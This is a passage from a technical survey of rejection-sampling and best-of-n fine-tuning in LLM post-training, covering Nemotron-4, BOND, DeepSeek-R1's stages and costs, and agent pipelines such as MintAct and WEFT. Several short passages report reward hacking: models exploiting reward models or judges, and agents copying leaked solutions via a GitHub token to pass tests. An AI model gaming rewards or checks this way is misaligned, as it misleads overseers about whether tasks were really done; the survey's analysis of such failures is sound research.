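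NVIDIA drew several answers per prompt for its preference data. It chose the preferred answer using known answers, programs that check instructions, or a judge. At first the judge was a language model that compared two answers, but NVIDIA switched to its reward model after testing both on the Chat-Hard part of RewardBench, where the better answer is difficult to identify. The reward model was right 87% of the time and the language-model judge 54%, barely better than guessing. With such a weak judge, selection from many similar answers would be almost random.

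The preference data went into DPO and then three rounds of Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO). DPO uses only which answer is better, while RPO also uses how much better it is. Both added a small SFT loss on the preferred answer, so these stages also included some training on selected answers.

NVIDIA published scores after every stage. General SFT raised the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, from 6.79 to 7.99, and the preference stages raised it to 8.22. On the strictest measure of IFEval, the model scored 61.4% after general SFT, 61.7% after DPO and 79.9% after RPO. These scores are more informative than those most developers published, but they don't show the effect of the reward threshold, because NVIDIA didn't report results for a version trained on unfiltered dialogues.

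### BOND: training towards the best-of-n distribution

Google DeepMind's BOND, short for best-of-N distillation, combines fine-tuning on selected answers with RL in one loss. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, begin by deriving the exact distribution that best-of-n produces. Suppose no two different answers have the same reward. Let $p_<(y)$ be the probability that a random answer from the reference policy scores lower than $y$, and let $p_\le(y)$ also include the probability of drawing $y$ itself. Best-of-n returns $y$ when none of the $n$ draws scores higher and at least one of them is $y$, so

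$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) = p_\le(y)^n - p_<(y)^n.$$

For example, if a model gives an answer 1% of the time and that answer scores above 89% of its output, best-of-n with $n = 8$ returns it $0.90^8 - 0.89^8$, or 3.7%, of the time. It returns an equally common answer from the middle of the ranking only 0.06% of the time.

Sessa and colleagues show that this distribution is also the exact solution of the usual KL-penalized RL objective when the reward is $\log p_\le(y)$ plus a correction and the KL coefficient is $1/(n-1)$. The correction is nearly constant when answers rarely repeat. The reward depends only on an answer's rank, so stretching the scale of the reward model's scores has no effect. The logarithm also makes avoiding bad answers more important than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median adds 3.9 to the reward, while moving from the median to the top adds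 only 0.7.

BOND trains the policy $\pi$ to match this distribution by minimizing a weighted sum of two KL divergences:

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi\big] + w\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{BoN}}\big].$$

The first divergence is an average over best-of-n answers, and minimizing it is the same as SFT on those answers. Sessa and colleagues say RAFT and Llama 2's rejection sampling do this. The second is an average over the policy's own current answers. Minimizing it uses a policy gradient, as in full RL, and makes low-ranked answers less likely. Setting $w = 0$ therefore gives fine-tuning on selected samples, and $w = 1$ gives RL with a rank-based reward.

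Sessa and colleagues compared $w = 0$, 0.5 and 1 on a news summarization task with a T5 model and $n = 8$. The $w = 0$ run, which only imitated the selected answers, had clearly lower reward ranks than the other two. The mixed loss ($w = 0.5$) had about the same reward ranks as pure RL ($w = 1$) and also reduced both divergences. Because all three runs had the same target distribution, this is fairly direct evidence that learning from the policy's own answers adds something to imitation. The evidence comes from one small task, and the results appear only as charts.

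Sampling with a large $n$ takes a lot of compute, so BOND can reach it gradually by repeating best-of-2. Best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 distribution gives best-of-4, and five rounds in total give best-of-32. This assumes each training stage matches its target distribution perfectly, and the RAFT results suggest that a trained model may fall well short.

The practical version, J-BOND, uses a slowly moving copy of the policy, called the anchor, as its reference. For each prompt, one training step does the following:

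1. The current policy writes one answer, and the anchor writes two.
2. The reward model scores all three. The better anchor answer becomes an SFT target.
3. The policy's answer gets a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. This reward goes into the policy gradient.
4. An additional KL penalty keeps the policy close to the anchor. After the update, the anchor's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the policy's, 2% in the main comparison.

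The value $\log 16$ makes a median answer's average reward equal to its ideal reward, $\log p_\le(y)$. A median answer loses to both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\tfrac{1}{4}\log 16 = \log 0.5$.

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, which they ran with two samples per prompt and four KL coefficients from 0.001 to 1. On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a higher reward for a given KL divergence than any of the REINFORCE runs. However, J-BOND generated three answers per prompt instead of two, so the two methods didn't use equal compute for sampling. The comparison didn't include PPO or plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

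Google used J-BOND for Gemma 1.1 2B and 7B, RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B, and CodeGemma 1.1. Gemma 1.1 7B outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2 in safety and instruction following, but the two models differ in far more than their post-training algorithm.

### What the developers say the stage contributed

Apple makes the most specific claim about what rejection sampling is good for. It found that rejection sampling was more effective for instruction following and writing, while algorithms that learn from bad answers, such as online RL and DPO, improved mathematics and other reasoning more. It gives no scores for this comparison. The pattern is plausible. A single wrong step can invalidate a proof, so a model may need to learn which steps to avoid, whereas good examples may be enough to teach a style of writing. When Apple announced the models, it credited iTeC and MDLOO together with significantly improving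 instruction following, so the announcement doesn't show how much each contributed.

Among these developers, only the open Tulu 3 project had a disappointing trial, and it left a deeper study to future work. Its candidates, scorer and starting model may have differed greatly from Apple's, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

The table summarizes the pipelines that went into released models.

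| Model | Source of the answers | Selection | Other training | Reported scale and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | Best current model and the previous generation | Known answers, votes and a reward model | GRPO afterwards | 2.5 million solutions in words; effect not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Specialists trained with SFT and RL | Rejection sampling | RL afterwards | 1.5 million SFT examples in total |
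| Apple's models | Committee of recent and earlier models | Reward model, best answer per prompt | DPO, IPO and online RL in the same cycle | Over 1 million answers for the on-device model; better for writing and instructions, without figures |
| Nemotron-4 340B | One greedy dialogue per prompt | Reward threshold | DPO, then RPO | 200,000 general SFT examples, including other data; effect of the filter not reported |
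| Gemma 1.1 | Two anchor answers and one policy answer per prompt | Reward model, better anchor answer | Policy gradient in the same update | Higher reward than REINFORCE at the same KL divergence |

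## DeepSeek-R1 in 2025: rejection sampling between two reinforcement learning stages

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its training pipeline has two full reinforcement learning stages, with rejection-sampling fine-tuning between them. DeepSeek described the method in a preprint that month and published a revised version in *Nature* later that year. The revision added benchmark scores after every stage, a breakdown of the fine-tuning data and the cost of training, which few other developers have published.

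The pipeline has four stages, and DeepSeek named the model that came out of each:

1. Dev1 is DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind DeepSeek-V3, after fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples.
2. Dev2 is Dev1 after RL on reasoning problems.
3. For Dev3, DeepSeek sampled answers from Dev2, kept the correct and readable ones, added general data and fine-tuned on the mixture.
4. R1 is Dev3 after a second round of RL, on general requests as well as reasoning problems.

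### R1-Zero: RL with no fine-tuning first

DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the pretrained model. A program rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required place. DeepSeek avoided a neural reward model because it had found that the model being trained can exploit one during large-scale RL. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the preprint).

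R1-Zero was still a poor product because its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. It also won only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge answers to general requests.

In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025), DeepSeek argues that SFT on human answers can limit a model, because people tend to leave out the reflection and checking that it needs to learn. Answers sampled from an RL-trained model avoid this problem because they include whatever checking the model does. DeepSeek also acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. So although R1-Zero was trained without an SFT stage, its base model had probably already seen a good deal of worked reasoning.

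### A small starting set made from filtered samples

To make the data for Dev1, which it calls "cold-start" data, DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning prompts and sampled several answers to each from R1-Zero at a temperature of 1.0. It kept the answers that were correct and readable. A symbolic algebra program compared mathematical results, and rules caught repetition and mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3 then cleaned up the reasoning and wrote a summary of each solution. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural first-person style. A language model generated more data using their rewrites as examples, and annotators checked the output.

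DeepSeek used a form of rejection sampling twice, both times sampling from a model already trained with RL. Lambert says the cold-start set had more than 100,000 samples, but both versions of *DeepSeek-R1* report thousands.

For code, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. These competition sites do not publish their original tests, so DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V2.5 write programs to generate new ones. DeepSeek then ran known correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and chose tests that exposed errors in known incorrect ones. This filtering makes the tests more trustworthy than those in Llama 3's pipeline, which the model wrote for its own solutions.

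Dev1 scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero, but its AlpacaEval win rate was 50.1%, twice R1-Zero's. Training on a few thousand edited examples made the model's answers much more presentable but did not give it most of R1-Zero's mathematical ability.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems

DeepSeek then trained Dev1 with GRPO. If the $G$ answers to a question have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

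$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Let $\rho_i$ be the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy generated it. GRPO maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where the clipping removes the incentive to keep pushing an answer's probability once it has moved far enough in the right direction. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference policy in the KL term with the latest policy, so the penalty limited how quickly the model changed more than how far it could eventually go.

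Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question, each with a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. If four are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 15 are correct, each correct answer gets only 0.26, while the wrong one gets −3.87. Rejection sampling that keeps every correct answer would train on all 15 and discard the wrong one. If all 16 are correct, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question, but rejection sampling would still add all 16 answers to the training data.

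DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems, using a smaller model with 16 billion parameters. PPO has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how it estimates the advantage of each token. At the default of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after DeepSeek raised $\lambda$ to 1.0. This is a good reason to be careful with older comparisons in which rejection sampling beat PPO, such as the one by Dong and colleagues.

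To stop Dev2 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent and had little effect on mathematics scores, but slightly lowered coding scores.

### How DeepSeek filtered the answers

Once the RL had converged, DeepSeek used Dev2 to generate a much larger dataset. It sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. For many prompts, a program could check the answer with fixed rules, as in the RL stage. DeepSeek also added prompts whose answers could not easily be compared with a reference answer by rules. For these, it gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, the reference answer and Dev2's answer, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote an analysis and labelled Dev2's answer correct or incorrect.

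A judge like this was safer to use for rejection sampling than for RL, because it scored one batch of answers from a fixed model, which had no chance to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. DeepSeek considers such judges reliable when the right answer is short and well defined, but less reliable for open-ended writing.

DeepSeek also removed answers whose reasoning contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. These rules select for readability, which the correctness reward in RL does not measure.

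Rejection sampling left about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek does not report how many answers it drew per prompt, how many it rejected, or whether it limited the number kept for each prompt. Without a limit, easy prompts would have supplied a disproportionate share of the samples.

About 200,000 other samples covered subjects such as writing, factual questions and translation. DeepSeek reused part of DeepSeek-V3's SFT data and had DeepSeek-V3 write reasoning for some of the tasks, though not for simple messages such as "hello". Human annotators checked the reasoning. The paper's revised version adds that these samples included software engineering data, such as program repair and web development.

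The full dataset had 804,745 samples with an average length of 5,355 tokens:

| Subject | Samples | Average tokens | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| Science (STEM) | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |

The last two columns come from multiplying DeepSeek's figures. The total is about 4.3 billion tokens, only 6% of them in the general samples. If the loss gives every token equal weight, the general data had much less influence than its share of the samples suggests. The four technical subjects total about 627,000 samples, slightly more than the 600,000 reasoning samples, perhaps because the table includes the software engineering data under code.

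Early in the project, DeepSeek had tried Monte Carlo tree search, a more elaborate way of finding good answers. A value model guided the search by scoring partial solutions. DeepSeek trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found, then repeated the process. This is close to Anthony and colleagues' expert iteration, but DeepSeek could not get it to keep improving the language model. Text offers far more possible moves than a board game, and the value model was hard to train. DeepSeek also found that reward models that score individual steps were good at ranking finished answers, but judged the benefit too small for the extra computation in large-scale RL.

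### Fine-tuning restarted from the base model

Secondary accounts disagree about which model DeepSeek fine-tuned on this data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says the SFT continued from the RL checkpoint, Dev2. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, calls the stage "Re-start with SFT".

The second account is right. In the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek says it fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base for two epochs on the roughly 800,000 samples. In the revised version, it says it fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base for two to three epochs in both SFT stages, the cold start and this one. The batch size was 128, and the learning rate fell from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

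The weight changes from the first RL stage therefore did not carry over directly into Dev3 or the final R1, which could learn from Dev2 only through the text it generated. Dev3 is a distilled copy of Dev2, the same size and built on the same pretrained model. STaR and ReST-EM also restarted from the pretrained model, but neither had a long RL run to discard.

Restarting from DeepSeek-V3-Base meant the model could learn reasoning and general conversation together from cleaned examples. If DeepSeek had continued from Dev2, the new data would have had to train away Dev2's unwanted behaviors, including any tendency to mix languages.

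The restart also makes Dev1 and Dev3 easier to compare. Both were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and DeepSeek reports the same training settings for each. Dev1 scored 59.0% on AIME and Dev3 scored 78.1%, so ordinary SFT could produce a strong reasoning model when it had enough good data. The comparison cannot separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity, because Dev3's dataset was more than a hundred times larger and also came from a different sampler.

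### Scores after each stage

The table gives the scores that DeepSeek published for the intermediate models, with the change from the previous stage in brackets. Aider-Polyglot tests whether a model can edit code in several programming languages, and LiveCodeBench consists of recent competition problems.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 (cold start) | Dev2 (first RL) | Dev3 (rejection sampling and SFT) | R1 (second RL) |
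|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 (+15.0) | 78.1 (+4.1) | 79.8 (+1.7) |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 (+5.7) | 62.1 (+6.3) | 87.6 (+25.5) |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 (+18.9) | 44.8 (+19.2) | 53.3 (+8.5) |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 58.8 | 73.3 | 81.8 (+8.5) | 81.4 (−0.3) | 83.4 (+2.0) |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 17.1 | 23.2 | 30.4 (+7.1) | 33.2 (+2.8) | 34.4 (+1.3) |

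Because of the restart, Dev3 is a fresh model that learned from the filtered answers of Dev2, an RL-trained model. The difference between their results therefore doesn't measure what a further training stage added to Dev2. Matching Dev2 would already have been a success, and Dev3 matched or beat it on these five measures.

A student model can outperform its teacher because the filter removes the teacher's mistakes. Dev2 gave some wrong answers, but the reasoning samples used to train Dev3 contained only answers that a rule or a judge had accepted. This may account for part of the 4.1-point gain on AIME, though that gain amounts to little more than one of the 30 problems. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts per problem, which reduces the noise from sampling, but the gain might be smaller on a different set of problems.

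The LiveCodeBench changes are small too. The scores for medium problems are consistent with a set of 74 problems attempted eight times each, which would make the drop at Dev3 two answers out of 592. DeepSeek concludes that every stage significantly improved performance on complex coding problems. For the rejection-sampling stage, that conclusion holds at most for the hard problems.

The one clear drop was on C-Eval, a test of knowledge in Chinese, where accuracy fell from 91.9% in Dev2 to 86.4% in Dev3, then returned to 91.8% after the second RL stage. The recovery suggests that the model still had the knowledge in Dev3 but had become worse at using it on the test. The mix of data may explain the drop. C-Eval is multiple-choice, and DeepSeek's RL data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, about 15% of the prompts, while science made up only about 1% of the samples for Dev3. DeepSeek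 did not test this explanation.

### Why this doesn't isolate rejection sampling

Dev3 differed from Dev2 in its starting point and its data. It started from the pretrained model and was trained on new prompts as well as filtered answers, and about 200,000 of its training samples did not come from Dev2.

DeepSeek attributes the two largest gains to the new data, crediting the large amount of non-reasoning data for the gain on AlpacaEval and the code engineering data for the gain on Aider-Polyglot. If that is right, selecting answers from Dev2 contributed little to either gain. The AIME result is the best evidence for the selected samples, because data on writing and translation is unlikely to help much with competition mathematics, but the new reasoning prompts are another possible cause.

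*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says, as DeepSeek does, that the stage was meant to improve writing, role-playing and other general tasks. On that view, the 600,000 rejection-sampled examples served mainly to preserve the model's reasoning ability while DeepSeek retrained it on general data.

Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base on the reasoning samples alone would show how much of Dev2's ability they transfer, and repeating that run without the correctness filter would show what the filter contributes. Starting the second RL stage directly from Dev2 would test whether the fine-tuning stage in between is necessary. The published stage scores don't cover any of these runs.

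R1-Zero shows roughly what RL can do without any SFT. Its AIME score was within two points of R1's, and it beat R1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (75.8% to 71.5%), and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%). R1 was far ahead on general requests and on editing code. The cold start and the rejection-sampling stage were therefore not needed to reach this level in mathematics, though DeepSeek used about two and a half times as much computation to train R1-Zero as to train R1.

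### The second RL stage

R1's final stage again used rules to reward correct answers to reasoning problems. For general requests, it used one reward model for helpfulness, with 66,000 prompts, and another for harmlessness, with 12,000. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the harmlessness model scored everything R1 wrote.

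The win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended requests, rose by 25.5 points in this stage of RL with reward models, four times the gain at the SFT stage. This result doesn't fit well with DeepSeek's explanation of why the pipeline needs both methods. DeepSeek describes RL as the way to discover better reasoning, and SFT as crucial for open-ended questions and creative writing, where a reliable reward is hard to define. For its own models, Apple had reported the opposite of DeepSeek's scores, with rejection sampling more effective for writing and instruction following.

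The order of the stages may explain some of this. The second RL stage started from a model that had already learned to answer general requests, and it might have achieved less if it had started from Dev2. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as the judge, and training against a reward model can train a policy to produce answers that such judges score highly. DeepSeek saw this kind of problem in one experiment with its helpfulness reward model, where the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

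### What the data cost

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the training costs, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour for an Nvidia H800 GPU:

| | R1-Zero | Creating the SFT data | R1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 101,000 | 5,000 | 41,000 | 147,000 |
| Cost | $202,000 | $10,000 | $82,000 | $294,000 |

Creating the data accounted for 3.4% of the total cost, or about an eighth of what DeepSeek spent on training R1. DeepSeek does not divide the R1 figure between the two RL stages and the fine-tuning, so the cost of the whole rejection-sampling stage is unknown.

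The low price depends on a strong sampler. A model that solves most of its prompts wastes few answers, and Dev2 reached that level only after an RL run. That run started from examples generated by R1-Zero, whose training was the most expensive item in the table. A developer without such a model could not produce the same dataset for $10,000 of computation, but one that had already paid for the RL could add the stage for very little.

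The $294,000 total also leaves out the base model, on which DeepSeek had spent about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Nor does the table list DeepSeek's preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on a different type of GPU.

### Copying the data into smaller models

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families for two to three epochs, without RL. DeepSeek calls these models distilled versions of R1, but the teacher for the reasoning data was Dev2, because DeepSeek sampled those answers before Dev3 and R1 existed.

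DeepSeek tested whether RL could do as well by training Qwen2.5-32B directly with GRPO on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. Each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the model trained on over five million answers, more than six times the number in the distillation dataset. DeepSeek called the resulting model Qwen2.5-32B-Zero.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
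|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | RL from the base model | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on the 800,000 samples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT on the 800,000 samples | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT on the 800,000 samples | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | SFT on the 800,000 samples | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

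Distillation produced a better model than RL on every benchmark when both started from the same 32B base model. On AIME, the distilled 32B model scored 25.6 points higher than the RL-trained one and came within 1.4 points of Dev2, which has 671 billion parameters (37 billion active for each token). Even the distilled 7B model beat the RL-trained 32B model on both mathematics tests, though it did worse on science and code.

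These results are strong evidence that a developer with access to a much better reasoning model should start by training on its answers. They provide little evidence about whether rejection sampling is a better algorithm than GRPO. In the RL run, the 32B model had to find good answers itself, whereas the distilled model was trained on answers from a far larger model that had learned to write them through RL. A fair test would sample answers from the 32B model, fine-tune it on the correct ones and repeat, using the same number of answers as the RL run.

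How much RL achieves also depends on the starting model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, a 7B model and a 16B model showed no meaningful improvement on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. A model that seldom finds a correct answer gives GRPO little to learn from. Rejection sampling would also keep few of its answers, so fine-tuning a small model on its own samples might have failed for the same reason.

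DeepSeek found that applying RL to the distilled models after fine-tuning them on selected answers improved them significantly further, although it published no scores for this. The second RL stage similarly improved Dev3.

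## Pipelines of 2025 and 2026: specialist models, agents and on-policy distillation

In DeepSeek-R1's pipeline, one RL-trained model generated the reasoning data for the next. Several later pipelines use RL to train a specialist model for each domain, then combine the specialists. One way to combine them is to fine-tune a single model on their successful samples. By 2026, developers were also merging the specialists' weights directly or training one model to match the specialists token by token.

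*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), explains why a developer might want specialist models. When one RL run covers every domain, a domain with a strong learning signal can improve at the expense of the others, and a fault that starts in one domain can spread. Separate runs each need less computation, and different teams can tune them on different clusters. However, a skill learned in one domain can't help the others during training.

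### One specialist for each kind of device

Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MintAct*, trained models at Apple that operate phones, desktop computers and websites from screenshots, and that also call software tools. The models have 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Here a sample is a *trajectory*, the whole record of screenshots, reasoning and actions in one attempt at a task. The pipeline works as follows:

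1. Gao and colleagues fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on single screenshots, then on about 178,000 multi-step trajectories that other models generated and that passed automatic checks.
2. Starting from that checkpoint, they run RL separately for phones, desktops, websites and tool use, which gives four specialists.
3. Each specialist attempts the SFT tasks in its own domain, once per task for the three kinds of device and four times for tool use. A vision-language model judges which attempts succeeded.
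4. They fine-tune the checkpoint from step 1 for one epoch on the successful trajectories, with each domain making up a quarter of the mix.
5. A final RL run trains the model on phone and desktop tasks together.

Gao and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 rejection sampling, but a single attempt per task provides no alternatives to choose from. For three of the four domains, this is the kind of filtering that NVIDIA used for Nemotron-4. The filter left about 37,800 trajectories for phones, 21,000 for desktops, 7,000 for websites and 24,000 for tool use. If balancing kept the total the same, each web trajectory appeared about three times.

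A vision-language judge also supplied the reward in the specialists' RL. A specialist that had learned to satisfy the judge without finishing the task could therefore get the same behaviour past the filter. The benchmarks use their own official scoring, which gives some protection against mistaking this for progress. These are the scores for the 8B model:

| Benchmark | After SFT | RL specialist | After training on specialists' samples | After joint RL |
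|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 63.8 | 67.8 | 68.1 | 67.0 |
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop) | 42.6 | 49.2 | 43.1 | 48.9 |
| Weblica (web) | 57.5 | 77.1 | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| Online-Mind2Web (web) | 30.0 | 39.8 | 36.3 | 39.1 |
| MM-ToolSandBox (tools) | 19.8 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 24.5 |

The merged model matched the specialist on phones but not on the web or desktop, although Gao and colleagues write that it matches each specialist in its own domain. It kept 78% and 64% of the specialist's improvement on the two web benchmarks, but only 8% on the desktop, or 0.5 of 6.6 points. The smaller models' desktop scores also rose by only 0.6 points at 2B and 2.5 at 4B, compared with 10.9 and 8.9 on phones.

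The choice of tasks may have contributed. The desktop specialist did its RL on about 3,000 tasks that the SFT model solved roughly half the time, but the samples for merging came from the SFT tasks, which another model had already solved. Successes on those tasks might contain little of what the specialist learned during RL. However, Gao and colleagues chose the phone tasks in the same way, and the phone specialist's skills transferred in full, so some other difference must also have mattered.

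### What happens without the filtered samples

Gao and colleagues also ran joint RL on phone and desktop tasks directly from the SFT checkpoint. Comparing that model with the final one comes close to the test that most developers don't publish, a pipeline with only this stage removed:

| Benchmark | SFT, then joint RL | SFT, specialists' samples, then joint RL |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 66.7 | 67.0 |
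| OSWorld-Verified (desktop) | 48.3 | 48.9 |
| Weblica (web) | 60.8 | 74.7 |
| Online-Mind2Web (web) | 32.8 | 39.1 |
| MM-ToolSandBox (tools) | 19.8 | 24.5 |

The extra stage made almost no difference in the two domains that joint RL covered, but it added 13.9 and 6.3 points on the web benchmarks, which joint RL did not cover. If the two RL runs used the same settings, the filtered samples helped mainly by bringing in skills from an RL run that the final stage didn't repeat.

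The web result doesn't show that imitation works better than RL. The web specialist learned its skills through RL and scored higher than the final model, and a joint run that included web tasks might have closed the gap. The tool-use gain is also less convincing than it looks, because the phone specialist scored 24.7 on MM-ToolSandBox without any RL on tool use, while the tool-use specialist scored 22.5. Scores on that benchmark can evidently change by several points for reasons unrelated to training on its tasks.

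### A fresh start between two RL stages

Tencent's pipeline for a model that controls robots and other physical agents, described in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), is closer to DeepSeek-R1's. The model has about 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token. Tencent first used a few tens of thousands of worked examples to teach it to reason before answering, then improved the reasoning with GRPO. After this first RL stage, Tencent used the model to generate fine-tuning data.

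For each question in a large pool that had only direct answers, the RL-trained model wrote four solutions. Tencent filtered them in three ways:

- The answer's reward had to reach a threshold set for that type of task.
- A language model had to judge the reasoning coherent, free of repetition and based on what was in the image.
- Tencent favoured questions on which the samples agreed about the answer.

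The first filter is needed because many of the answers are positions or measurements, which can be partly right. When the model points to a location, for example, its reward is $\max(0, 1 - d/200)$, where $d$ is the distance from the correct point, so an answer 40 units away gets 0.8. As in ReST, a threshold determines whether that counts as correct, but Tencent does not give the threshold values.

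The agreement filter is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Llama 3's minimum success rate for image questions had the same purpose, and both methods tend to remove hard questions. If a question were kept only when at least three of its four answers were correct, a question that the model solves 90% of the time would have a 95% chance of being kept. The chance would fall to 31% at a success rate of 50%, and to 3% at 20%. Tencent says it favoured agreement but doesn't say how strongly, so the loss of hard questions is unknown.

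Tencent combined the remaining examples, about a million, with the rest of the direct-answer data. Like DeepSeek with R1, it then fine-tuned the pretrained checkpoint, explaining that continuing from the RL-trained model would have carried over that model's narrow range of outputs. Tencent ran one cycle of sampling and retraining, which it found sufficient. For MintAct, Apple instead continued from the SFT checkpoint.

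Tencent then trained two specialists with RL, one on tasks with graded rewards, such as pointing, and the other on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as multiple choice. It had found that the graded tasks favoured short, decisive answers, whereas the others benefited from longer reasoning. Tencent merged the two specialists by fusing their parameters, not by training on filtered samples. It had used filtered samples earlier, to transfer reasoning ability from the first RL stage to a fresh model.

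The final model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for the previous generation's small model. Tencent had also changed the underlying language model, the training data and the RL, so the difference can't be credited to the sampling stage. Tencent justifies the stage by arguing that RL improves reasoning but is an expensive way to scale it up. This is plausible, but Tencent gives no cost figures to support it.

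### Why whole-trajectory filtering wastes long attempts

For an agent, the verifier often checks only the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests or a database contains the right entries. If one wrong step out of fifty makes the final result fail, the filter discards the whole run, including the correct steps.

Suppose a task has 20 parts, and the model completes each part correctly with the same probability, independently of the others. The table compares two ways of using three retries:

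| Success rate per part | One attempt at the whole task | Up to four attempts at the whole task | Up to four attempts at each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 40% | 99.8% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 4.5% | 97% |

In the last row, the model gets four out of five parts right, but four full attempts produce a usable trajectory less than 5% of the time. The filter also shifts the mix of tasks toward short and easy ones, which are much more likely to pass.

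Checking only the result can also let bad trajectories through. MBZUAI put a GitHub access token into the isolated environments where its agents worked, and the token accidentally gave them access to private repositories containing solutions to the tasks. An agent that copies a solution passes the tests, so a filter based on the result would accept its trajectory as a good example of problem-solving.

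### Resampling only the part that failed

Mao, He and colleagues (2026), in *WEFT*, avoided some of this waste by dividing tool-use tasks into small units, each with its own verifier. Their tasks have a median of 20 units, and a unit can involve several tool calls. The teacher is Kimi K3, a model from another developer, and it works through a task as follows:

1. The system saves the conversation so far and the state of the databases and files.
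2. Kimi K3 attempts the next unit.
3. A verifier checks the new state and the tools' outputs against the conditions for completing that unit.
4. If the attempt passes, the system keeps it and moves on. If it fails, the system deletes the attempt, restores the saved state and tries again, up to a fixed number of retries.
5. Once every unit has passed, the system joins the successful segments into one trajectory for SFT.

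Restoring the state matters because a failed attempt may already have cancelled a booking or overwritten a file. Mao and colleagues built a server that takes snapshots, so a retry doesn't have to repeat completed units.

They compared retrying single units with retrying whole trajectories, using the same tasks, verifier and number of accepted trajectories. The student had 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Retrying single units worked better at every retry limit from one to three. With a limit of three, it scored 1.85 points higher on Toolathlon-Verified and 2.17 points higher on AutomationBench, two tests of long tool-use workflows, but the two methods nearly tied on a third benchmark, Claw-Eval.

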